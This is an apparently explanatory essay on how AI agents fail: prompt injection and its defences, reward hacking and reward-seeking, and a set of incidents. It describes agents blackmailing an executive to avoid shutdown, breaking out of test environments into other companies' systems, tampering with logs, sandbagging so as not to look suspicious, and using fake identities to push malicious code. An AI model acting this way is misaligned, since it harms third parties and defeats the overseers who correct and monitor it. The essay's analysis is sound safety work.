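Retraining has brought the clearest gains, since reasoning models did not self-condition in the dictionary test and newer models barely drift under pressure. Hamilton found that better models had a lower overall risk of failure, but that their κ did not clearly move towards the human value. If he is right, developers have made agents fail less often without making them recover as people do. But κ comes from the same kind of curve that Zhao showed to be ambiguous, so people and models could also differ in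 κ because they find different tasks hard.

Restarting an agent from a verified result works only when the result can be checked. The furniture supplier could have a program confirm from the warehouse database that the hotel returned 60 chairs, then give a new run only that number and the invoice. A program could not confirm a judgement such as whether to keep a difficult customer.

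## How outsiders can misdirect an agent through what it reads

An agent that makes no mistakes of its own can still do harm if a stranger has written part of what it reads. Web pages, emails and shared files enter the record that the model uses to choose its next action. Anyone who can add text to one of them can include an instruction that the model may follow, which is called *prompt injection*.

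This works because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of every email it reads in one stream of text. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentDojo* that the model has no formal way to tell instructions from data. Ordinary software keeps the two separate, so typing "pay me double" in the surname field doesn't change how a payroll program runs. An agent's scaffold can label a passage as the output of a tool, and developers train models to distrust instructions that appear there, but training doesn't guarantee that a model will respect the label.

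### A stranger's email in the inbox

Suppose a manager at the furniture supplier asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. The model calls a tool that returns 30 messages, and the scaffold adds them to the record. One is an advertisement from a stranger that includes an instruction for the assistant to send the supplier's customer list to an outside address. The record now contains two requests in ordinary English, one from the manager and one from the stranger. If the model treats both as part of its job, it will find the list, email it and then write the summary. The manager will read a good summary and have no reason to suspect that the list was sent.

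The theft needs three things together, which the programmer Willison (2025) lists in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Without access to the customer list, the assistant has nothing to steal. If it never reads strangers' email, it never sees the instruction. If it can't send anything out, the worst it can do is write a bad summary. Many useful assistants need all three, and removing the last takes care because even opening a web page sends some information to whoever runs the site.

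Some other harms require only that an agent read untrusted text and have a tool that can change something. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an attacker plants instructions for an agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. No data leaves the inbox, but the user misses the deadline.

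### AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo to measure how often such attacks work and what the defences cost. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has tasks for the user, such as paying a bill, and goals for an attacker, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting:

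40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases

The researchers use ordinary code to check what the agent changed, because text that fools the agent might also fool a language model used as the scorer. They measure how many tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it, how many it completes without harmful side effects during an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. The last measure isn't enough by itself, because an agent that refused to read any email would score perfectly on it but couldn't do tasks that require reading email.

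In 2024, one standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. The rate was 92% in the Slack workspace, where the attacker controlled much of what the agent read. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

One of the most effective defences was to have the model choose the tools it would need before it read any outside text, and have the scaffold withhold the rest. An assistant that had picked only a tool for reading email could not obey a later instruction to send email. This cut the attack's success rate to 7.5%. It doesn't help when the tools the task requires are also enough for the attack, as in 17% of the test cases, or when the agent can't tell which tools it needs until it has read something.

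AgentDojo's original attacks now reveal little about leading models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attacks like these had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025.

### How well current agents resist

The test with the missed deadline comes from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to misdirect 13 models. In nearly all the scenarios, they had to get the agent both to do something harmful and to hide it from the user in its final reply. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

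Dziemian and colleagues consider these rates an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, because contestants could see the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom know so much, but they can try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

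With q at 0.5%, 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

Repeated attempts to misdirect an agent aren't independent. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on operating a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, VentureBeat reported in early 2026. If attempts were independent, eight would have a 79% chance of at least one success. It took 200 to reach 78.6%, probably because attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and almost always failed in others. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, even without the extra safeguards.

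Newer models resist these attacks better. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios in mid-2026, according to The Decoder, though a test of that size can't rule out a true failure rate of about 2%. In a broader test by Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks made directly through chat, but on 3.77% of those in material that agents read, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

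Attackers have improved too. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 16 agents cooperate to attack a model in 100 simulated scenarios. The agents tried to make the model use a particular tool unrelated to the user's task. They saw the result of each attempt, shared notes and tried again. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the first 150 attempts all failed.

| Model under attack | Attacked by Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacked by Gemini 4 Argon |
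|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% |

When attackers used their full allowance of 320 attempts against Gemini 4 Argon, its resistance fell from 87% to 66%. A model that looks completely safe against one attacker may therefore be vulnerable to a stronger or more patient one.

These figures don't measure how often real products would do harm, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google puts around its models and used mostly harmless actions. They chose such actions to test whether a model ignores strangers' instructions, rather than whether it recognises danger. A model that records a stranger's made-up blood pressure reading might still refuse to transfer money. With Google's defences on, a similar attack by a different model succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80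 AgentDojo scenarios, with only 25 attempts at each.

### Why defences pass fixed tests and then fail

A fixed test uses the same attacks every time, so a defence can pass by blocking those attacks and others like them. An attacker who adapts can see which attacks failed, change them and try again, and needs only one to get through.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences that add text to the prompt. One marks which text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside material. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

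Training a model to ignore planted instructions has a similar weakness. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a model trained on handwritten attacks may not resist unfamiliar ones, even in the same situation. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and notes that a large collection may contain many repeats of the same attack.

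Developers can also use a filter to catch suspicious text before the model reads it. One such filter, PIGuard, stopped every fixed attack on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of adaptive attacks succeeded, according to *AutoDojo* (2026). Filters can also block harmless text. The detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tried raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

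Checking a model's output can work better than relying on the model to protect itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine set-ups for keeping a model from revealing secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but when ordinary code checked the replies, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Code is good at finding a known password in a reply, but it would have more trouble spotting an ordinary-looking payment to the wrong person.

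Another option is to ask the user for approval before the agent does anything risky. The manager would probably refuse to send the customer list to an unknown address if the request showed the actual recipient and attachment. If it showed only the agent's description, a misdirected agent could get approval by describing the email as routine.

Safeguards around Opus 4.8 lowered the success rate of single attacks on coding tasks from 7.03% to 2.09%, according to VentureBeat. But OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection, The Decoder reports. Some researchers therefore design agents to stay safe even when an attack misdirects the model.

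### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design from 2025, keeps the model that plans the work away from untrusted text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its parts. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to send Anna, a colleague, the delivery date from the warehouse's latest email.

1. A *privileged* model sees the manager's request but not the email. It writes a plan to find the email, extract the date and send it to Anna.
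2. A *quarantined* model reads the email and extracts the date. It has no tools, so planted text can change only what it returns.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before every tool call, it checks whether the security policies allow that data to be used that way.

If the email contains an instruction to send out the customer list, the agent doesn't send it, because the plan has no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. If the plan takes Anna's address from an email, a stranger could replace that address with another. But the interpreter has a record that the address came from an untrusted source, so a suitable policy can stop the message.

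This protection doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack. If the interpreter works and the policies are right, planted text can't add steps to the plan or send data where the policies forbid it. But planted text can still make the data wrong. The quarantined model might return a false delivery date, which the interpreter would send to Anna as planned. Debenedetti and colleagues had pointed out this limit of isolation in 2024, with the example of a hotel listing that makes an assistant always recommend that hotel.

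*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping "comparable task performance". CaMeL is likely to reduce task completion more when each discovery determines the next step. The supplier's invoice agent, for example, searched the returns database only because the hotel's email mentioned chairs "we sent back". A planner that can't read the email would have to include that search from the start, or the supplier would wrongly refuse the credit. Like GraphFlow, CaMeL limits an agent's freedom to respond to what it finds. Someone also has to write the policies, and strict ones will block some legitimate work.

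### Agents with an owner and many visitors

A stranger who emails an agent is plainly an outsider, but agents also deal with colleagues, customers and other agents, who may have good reasons to ask for something. To see how agents handle such requests, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents for *Agents of Chaos* using OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to messages, files and scheduled tasks. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

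Each agent had its own virtual computer, an email account, a lasting memory and a shell for running commands. It could rewrite its own instructions. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also reach it by email or on Discord, a chat service. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

The agents did most of what people other than their owners asked, as long as the request didn't look harmful. An agent called Ash gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, then the contents of nine that were unrelated to the researcher. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number that was in an email. But when asked for messages and their contents, Jarvis handed over the same email with the number and bank details still in it.

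Agents could also mistake a stranger for their owner. When a researcher took the name of Ash's owner in an existing channel, Ash noticed that the account's ID was different and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. Ash had no record of the earlier conversation there and accepted the researcher as its owner. It deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and the researcher was able to reassign administrative access.

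A slower attack used Ash's memory. A researcher persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to save a link to the document. The researcher could still edit the document and later added new rules. Ash followed them, removing people from the server, sending emails without permission and trying to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with another agent unprompted. A filter that checked only the original document would have missed the rules added later.

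The agents resisted other attempts. One refused to spread a false announcement to other agents, no matter how the researcher disguised the instructions. Doug, one of the Claude agents, warned the other, Mira, that a researcher's requests for file access looked like manipulation, and Mira said it would stop complying.

The eleven case studies show that these failures can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues were looking for single counterexamples and did not document every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded. The agents also had unusually broad access, and their software was so immature that scheduled tasks often failed to run. The study can't show which of the two models is safer, because the researchers did not run the same tests on both.

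### Whose instructions an agent should follow

Shapira and colleagues conclude that these agents lack a *stakeholder model*, a coherent picture of whom they serve, who else their actions affect and what they owe each of them. The agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully. The researchers also argue that models can't reliably authenticate instructions because they process instructions and data in the same way. This is a strong objection to letting the model decide which instructions to trust. But software outside the model can check an account's ID and reject administrative commands from anyone except the owner, which would have stopped the impersonation in the private channel.

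An agent can't decide which requests to act on from the sender's identity alone. The supplier's invoice agent doesn't work for the hotels, but it has to act on their emails to handle complaints. If a hotel asks for a credit, the agent should look into it, but it should ignore an instruction to skip the returns database, even if both come in the same email from a genuine customer. To tell these requests apart, the agent needs to know what the supplier lets customers decide. Vague instructions make this harder, and *AutoDojo* found that attacks succeed considerably more often when the user's request leaves details open.

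Strict rules can also shut out the rightful owner. In another Discord experiment, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rightly refused to believe it, but they checked by asking the Discord account that the email had described as compromised, and an impostor would have given the same reassurance. They also rejected every other form of proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost the account would have had no way to convince them.

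## When agents pursue a task in ways nobody wanted

An agent can also do harm when nobody has tampered with its instructions. Suppose the furniture supplier trains its invoice agent on thousands of old disputes and counts a run as a success if the hotel accepts the settlement. Hotels accept most readily when they get everything they ask for. The supplier wanted fair settlements, but the score only measures whether the hotel accepts, so an agent that gives money away would score best.

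### How a shortcut takes over

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. The score can only approximate what people want, because it has to depend on something a program or another model can check, such as a test result or a customer's reply. This allows reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what people want. Each success makes the agent more likely to do the same again.

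The problem is older than language models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program from about a decade earlier that learned to play a boat-racing game. The program collected the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

A simplified model shows how a rare shortcut can take over. Suppose an agent uses the shortcut in a share x of its runs and works honestly in the rest. If the odds x / (1 − x) start at o₀, then after n rounds of training they are

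odds = o₀ × e^(ηΔn)

Here Δ is the average extra reward the shortcut earns over honest work, and η is the strength of each update. Suppose honest work passes 60% of the time and the shortcut 95%, so Δ is 0.35. With η at 1, a shortcut that starts in one run out of 1,000 reaches half of all runs after about 20 rounds and 99.9% of them after 40. If honest work passes 90% of the time, Δ is only 0.05 and reaching half takes about 138 rounds, so shortcuts spread fastest on tasks the agent can't yet do properly.

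*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests a similar idea on a real model. Its developers predicted changes in behaviour more accurately when they combined how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning with how much the reward favoured it. For the reward itself they used the equation

dR/dt = κησ_R

where R is the average reward, κη is a constant that describes the training method, and σ_R is how much the reward varies between attempts at the same task. If every attempt earns the same reward, training has nothing to prefer and R stops rising. The developers set the constant from a single run, and the equation's predictions then had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. They also found that changes to the reward predictably suppressed misbehaviour, so a developer who knows about a shortcut can often train it away.

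Shortcuts that nobody has thought of are a harder problem. Training can't reinforce a shortcut the agent never tries, and many shortcuts are beyond a weak agent's ability. OpenAI reports that most reward hacks are simple, such as finding an answer on a public website, but that they have become more complex as models have improved. In one case, a model that had to recreate a software package used an unknown flaw in its testing interface to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. A less capable model would have had to write the package or fail. In its reasoning, the model questioned whether this was allowed, then wrote "We just need solve. Fine." and continued.

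### Learning to please the scorer

Unlike the boat-racing program, language models have a concept of a scorer, because their training data describes how people train them. Some infer what the scorer probably rewards before they act, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. Meinke (2026) complains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that people keep confusing it with reward hacking, though a model can do either without the other.

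| | The model behaves as intended | The model takes an unintended route |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't consider the scorer | It solves a coding task | The boat circles and collects targets |
| It works out what the scorer rewards | It leaves the tests alone because the scorer would probably notice cheating | It fakes the test results because that would earn more |

The two models in the first column produce the same work, so a developer who looks only at results can't tell them apart. They may behave very differently once the scorer is absent or makes mistakes.

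In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its grader or its users by changing what it had learned about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and forum posts. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The styles are matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. If both copies write in the style their grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader rather than the users.

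The measure is the difference

gap = logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R))

R₁ is how often the model does something when the grader supposedly rewards it and the other party opposes it, and R₂ is how often it does so when the preferences are reversed. A positive gap, R₁ − R₂, means the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the other party's.

Højmark and colleagues had first tried documents that described only one party's preference, but this failed because the models inferred that the other parties probably liked the same style. The researchers avoided stating the preference directly in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test. They checked the final method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right party each time.

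They then examined saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that trained only for ability, with no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and leadership.

In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

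| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

According to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the late version was going against its developers when it followed the grader, whichever behavior the grader rewarded. Its odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times higher when the grader supposedly rewarded completion, while the early version's were about twice as high.

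These versions of o3 are not the product that OpenAI released, and the results cover only tasks like those in the tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, so the effect may appear only after a great deal of it, or it may depend on something particular to o3's training.

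In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with a copy trained to cheat on tests. On average, the original shifted 33 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, and the copy shifted 86. Learning one kind of cheating seems to have made the model more responsive to the grader in general.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

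Developers usually deal with a shortcut by training on more varied tasks, so that a trick that works on one fails on the rest. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. However, the framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work on every task, including working out what the scorer rewards.

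The simplified model of shortcuts shows why. Suppose an agent trains for 1,000 rounds, with ten rounds in each of 100 settings. Each setting has its own trick, which starts in one run out of 1,000 and has an advantage of 0.35. After ten rounds, the trick appears in only about 3% of runs. A habit of working out what the scorer rewards might start in only one run out of a million. But if it has the same advantage in every setting, it keeps spreading from one setting to the next and reaches half of all runs in about 40 rounds. If all 1,000 rounds took place in a single setting, the trick would keep its thousandfold lead over the habit.

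*Physics of RL* reached a similar result with a toy model. Reward-seeking came to dominate when training was varied enough, even if it started out very rare. That real models behave the same way is a hypothesis, which assumes that one general habit carries over between very different tasks. If the hypothesis is right, varying the training, which is the usual way to prevent particular shortcuts, encourages the general reward-seeking that produces them.

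Good traits might spread in the same way. OpenAI rewarded a set of beneficial traits during reinforcement learning and reports that the models' behaviour then improved more broadly. But a reward-seeking model would also do well on tests of good conduct if it recognised what they reward, so better scores don't show whether developers have produced a model with good traits or one that seeks reward.

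### A simulated case of blackmail

In the best-known experiment on harmful choices by agents, the agents had no score to maximize. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, put 16 leading models in charge of email at fictional companies and gave them harmless business goals. In one scenario, the agent learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the agent down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

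When the researchers removed both the planned shutdown and the conflict between the agent's goal and the company's, none of the models blackmailed the executive. Explicit instructions not to do such things made blackmail much less common but did not stop it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested.

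Critics object that the scenario encourages blackmail by leaving the agent few other ways to protect its goal and by putting an email about an affair in a short inbox, where it stands out as a plot device. A model trained on thousands of thrillers may simply be continuing the story. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism of research into whether AI systems scheme against people. They compare it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes, attributed human traits to animals and lacked a clear theory of what would count as success.

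Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that their scenarios were artificial and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The tests are still worth running because developers need to find failures before customers do. The reason for the behaviour also matters less to the victim than to the researcher, since the victim receives the threat even if the agent sent it because the emails resembled a thriller. But the 96% figure shouldn't be used as an estimate of behaviour outside the experiment, because real inboxes rarely present an agent with a single damaging secret and only an afternoon to use it.

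In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) later used the scenario, which they call "highly contrived", to study a version of Google's Gemini that had learned from example answers without reinforcement learning. They found that the tendency to blackmail came largely from the teacher, the model that had written those answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the behaviour, while deleting the prompts did not. Reward is therefore not the only source of unwanted behaviour, and developers can't count on removing it by filtering out the examples that look bad.

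### The Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, agents inside OpenAI broke out of their test environments and into the systems of other companies. The main target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's account gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note on a shared internal service, asking whether others have a missing file |
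| Late May | Agents gain internet access they should not have, and a team at OpenAI notices some of this activity |
| 4–8 July | Heavy use by agents knocks out the service; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the agents' messages, and resumes testing; agents set up a new message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and run code on dozens of its servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
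| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, who by then control one of its own research clusters; it informs Hugging Face and the public |

Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must find and use a security flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had intended them to work separately and without internet access. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and some agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test data into a public collection. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

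From 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, who investigated the incident with METR. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports that the main board held more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents divided up the work, offered one another help and sometimes got in one another's way.

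Greenblatt reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the results, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI explains that some agents had read the published version of the test, in which the scorer also checks whether the agent used the intended flaw. Many agents therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the right answer, but gained no points by it because OpenAI's own scorer did not check which flaw they used. They were trying to meet what they took to be the scorer's standard, much as the late versions of o3 did in the promise test.

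OpenAI found several causes. One was that agents persisted with hopeless tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Another was earlier training. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents tried more often to find hidden files or probe the limits of their tools, and some of these attempts earned reward. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages grew out of training in which agents were supposed to cooperate.

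Agents also adopted goals from one another. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Other agents called the activity unethical and refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps of their own to stop a transfer of private data. The same model behaved in both ways in nearly the same situation.

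OpenAI staff made the incident possible by running the test without many of the safeguards that surround the company's products, and without the monitoring of agents' reasoning that they used on much of their other internal work. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

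In September 2026, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, that calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one way people could lose control of AI. The panel notes that no human directed the individual steps. It doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It also says that stopping these agents doesn't prove people could stop more capable ones.

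The incident is strong evidence that agents can cooperate on a large intrusion that nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence that they want freedom or power for its own sake. Some began collecting passwords and access because these might help the group, and lost sight of their own tasks. But OpenAI attributes the activity mainly to attempts to pass a test. The evidence about motives also has gaps, because the outside investigators had six days and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. One of those agents had taken part in the attack, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

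### An Australian health portal and a British security test

Another OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI, not its agent, was responsible for the three months of silence, which may worry a government more than the breach itself. It is hard to tell whether the agent had misaligned goals without knowing its task and what its instructions allowed.

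In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a test with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to the institute's incident report, quoted by Techdirt, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages to real people to get them, or their AI tools, to run malicious code. The institute says no harm resulted.

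The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). To test whether the model had taken the maintainer for a character in the exercise, the researchers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall. When they asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said that it would be harmful, so it could evidently recognise the harm, but this did not stop it from attacking during the task.

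Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but said more often that they were being tested, so they may be better behaved or better at spotting a test. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, Anthropic (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and noted that the test had run with internet access on and the model's safeguards against cyberattacks off. Customers would normally use the model with those safeguards on.

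### The argument over the word "rogue"

News reports commonly called these agents "rogue". Techdirt objects that calling software "rogue" treats it as a person and hides more important issues. Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, describes two opposing views of the incidents. One is that they resulted from slapdash testing and poor network security, and the other is that the companies' models are about to escape their makers' control.

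Much supports the first view. OpenAI gave its agents tasks that might have no solution and no good way to stop, and rewarded similar cheating in training. It ran them with reduced safeguards and resumed testing after the agents caused an outage. Calling the agents rogue shifts attention from these decisions to the software, which can't be held responsible for them. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and scaffold, which suggests that much of the blame belongs to the setup.

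However, weak containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. A badly written payroll program may pay the wrong people, but it doesn't look for another way in when someone locks it out, or alter the logs afterwards. The British agent invented people and hid what it had done. Højmark and colleagues cite a similar case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In several of these cases, the model noted in its reasoning that the action might not be allowed, then took it anyway.

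Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, told Axios that relying on better-secured test environments is a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motivations, will look for the remaining holes. In a personal post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she calls the incident a major warning shot.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. If misalignment means any mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers want, then a badly chosen reward is one of its causes, and both sides can be right about the same agent. "Rogue" suggests something stronger, that the agent has abandoned the goal it was given. The ExploitGym agents, by contrast, mostly kept the goal of passing the test but ignored nearly every limit on how to pass it.

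The remaining disagreement matters to developers. If the task and the setup are at fault, developers can fix the problem with clearer rules, solvable tasks and stronger barriers. But if training has given models a lasting tendency to seek the scorer's approval, each fix will work only until the model finds a case the fix doesn't cover.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The two explanations predict different results when researchers change one part of the situation and leave the rest alone.

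| What researchers change | If the setup is at fault | If the model has a misaligned goal |
|---|---|---|
| They state plainly which actions are off limits | The behaviour stops | It continues, or the model hides it |
| They reward the agent for reporting that a task is impossible | It reports and stops | It stops only where it expects that reward |
| They change what the model has learned about its scorer, but not what users want | Its conduct barely changes | Its conduct follows the scorer |
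| They repair one kind of task and test the model on others | Other tasks with clear rules cause no trouble | The same conduct reappears in a new form |

Some results already bear on these predictions. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction supports the first explanation, but the company changed the instructions and the scaffold together, so it's unclear which mattered. A reduction of that size may also not be enough. If half of all runs had attempted an intrusion, a hundredfold drop would leave one in 200, or six out of 1,200 agents, and in July a single agent's request for help was enough to draw in others. The British replays support the second explanation, though telling a model that a person is real isn't the same as forbidding the attack. The o3 experiment is the most direct test of the third prediction. It supported a misaligned goal, but only for versions without safety training, and the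 result with Olmo 3 was the opposite.

OpenAI has begun to reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification and stopping safely. It would be good evidence for the first explanation if its next models also stop in situations unlike those in training, and evidence for the second if they stop only where a scorer is likely to check for it.

The results of all such experiments depend on how the model interprets its situation, which is increasingly hard to determine. OpenAI found that by the end of reinforcement learning to improve capabilities, some models reasoned so elaborately about how they were scored that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in a safety test. When Højmark and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 a conflict between a grader's preference and a user's, the model treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user.

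Models don't always write down such thoughts. Anthropic monitored the activity inside Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs of attention to a grader in about 5% of sampled runs, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers also suppressed the internal pattern that represented the grader in Claude Fable 5. The model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell, which is evidence that it had been using that pattern to earn the reward.

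## How people supervise agents at work

Nobody can reliably tell what goals a model is pursuing, so people who use agents at work supervise what the agents do. They can restrict what an agent is able to do before it starts, approve its steps, watch it work and answer its questions. They can also read the record afterwards or have another model review the agent's actions.

Much of the best evidence on how people supervise agents at work comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The study has two data sources. One is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers whose own software uses Anthropic's models. Anthropic could see each call's context but could not link calls into complete runs. The other is Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, though nearly all involved programming. To protect privacy, Claude classified the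 records and people did not read them.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

The supervisor sets permissions by listing the folders, websites and commands an agent may use, and has to guess beforehand what the job will need. Coding agents often work in a *sandbox*, an isolated area they can't act outside without approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions by its coding agent Codex stayed inside the sandbox.

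The sandbox also blocks harmless actions, such as fetching a web page, and users who tire of this loosen the rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule to allow certain commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which can do almost anything. OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff, including one that always let Codex start another copy of itself with approvals switched off.

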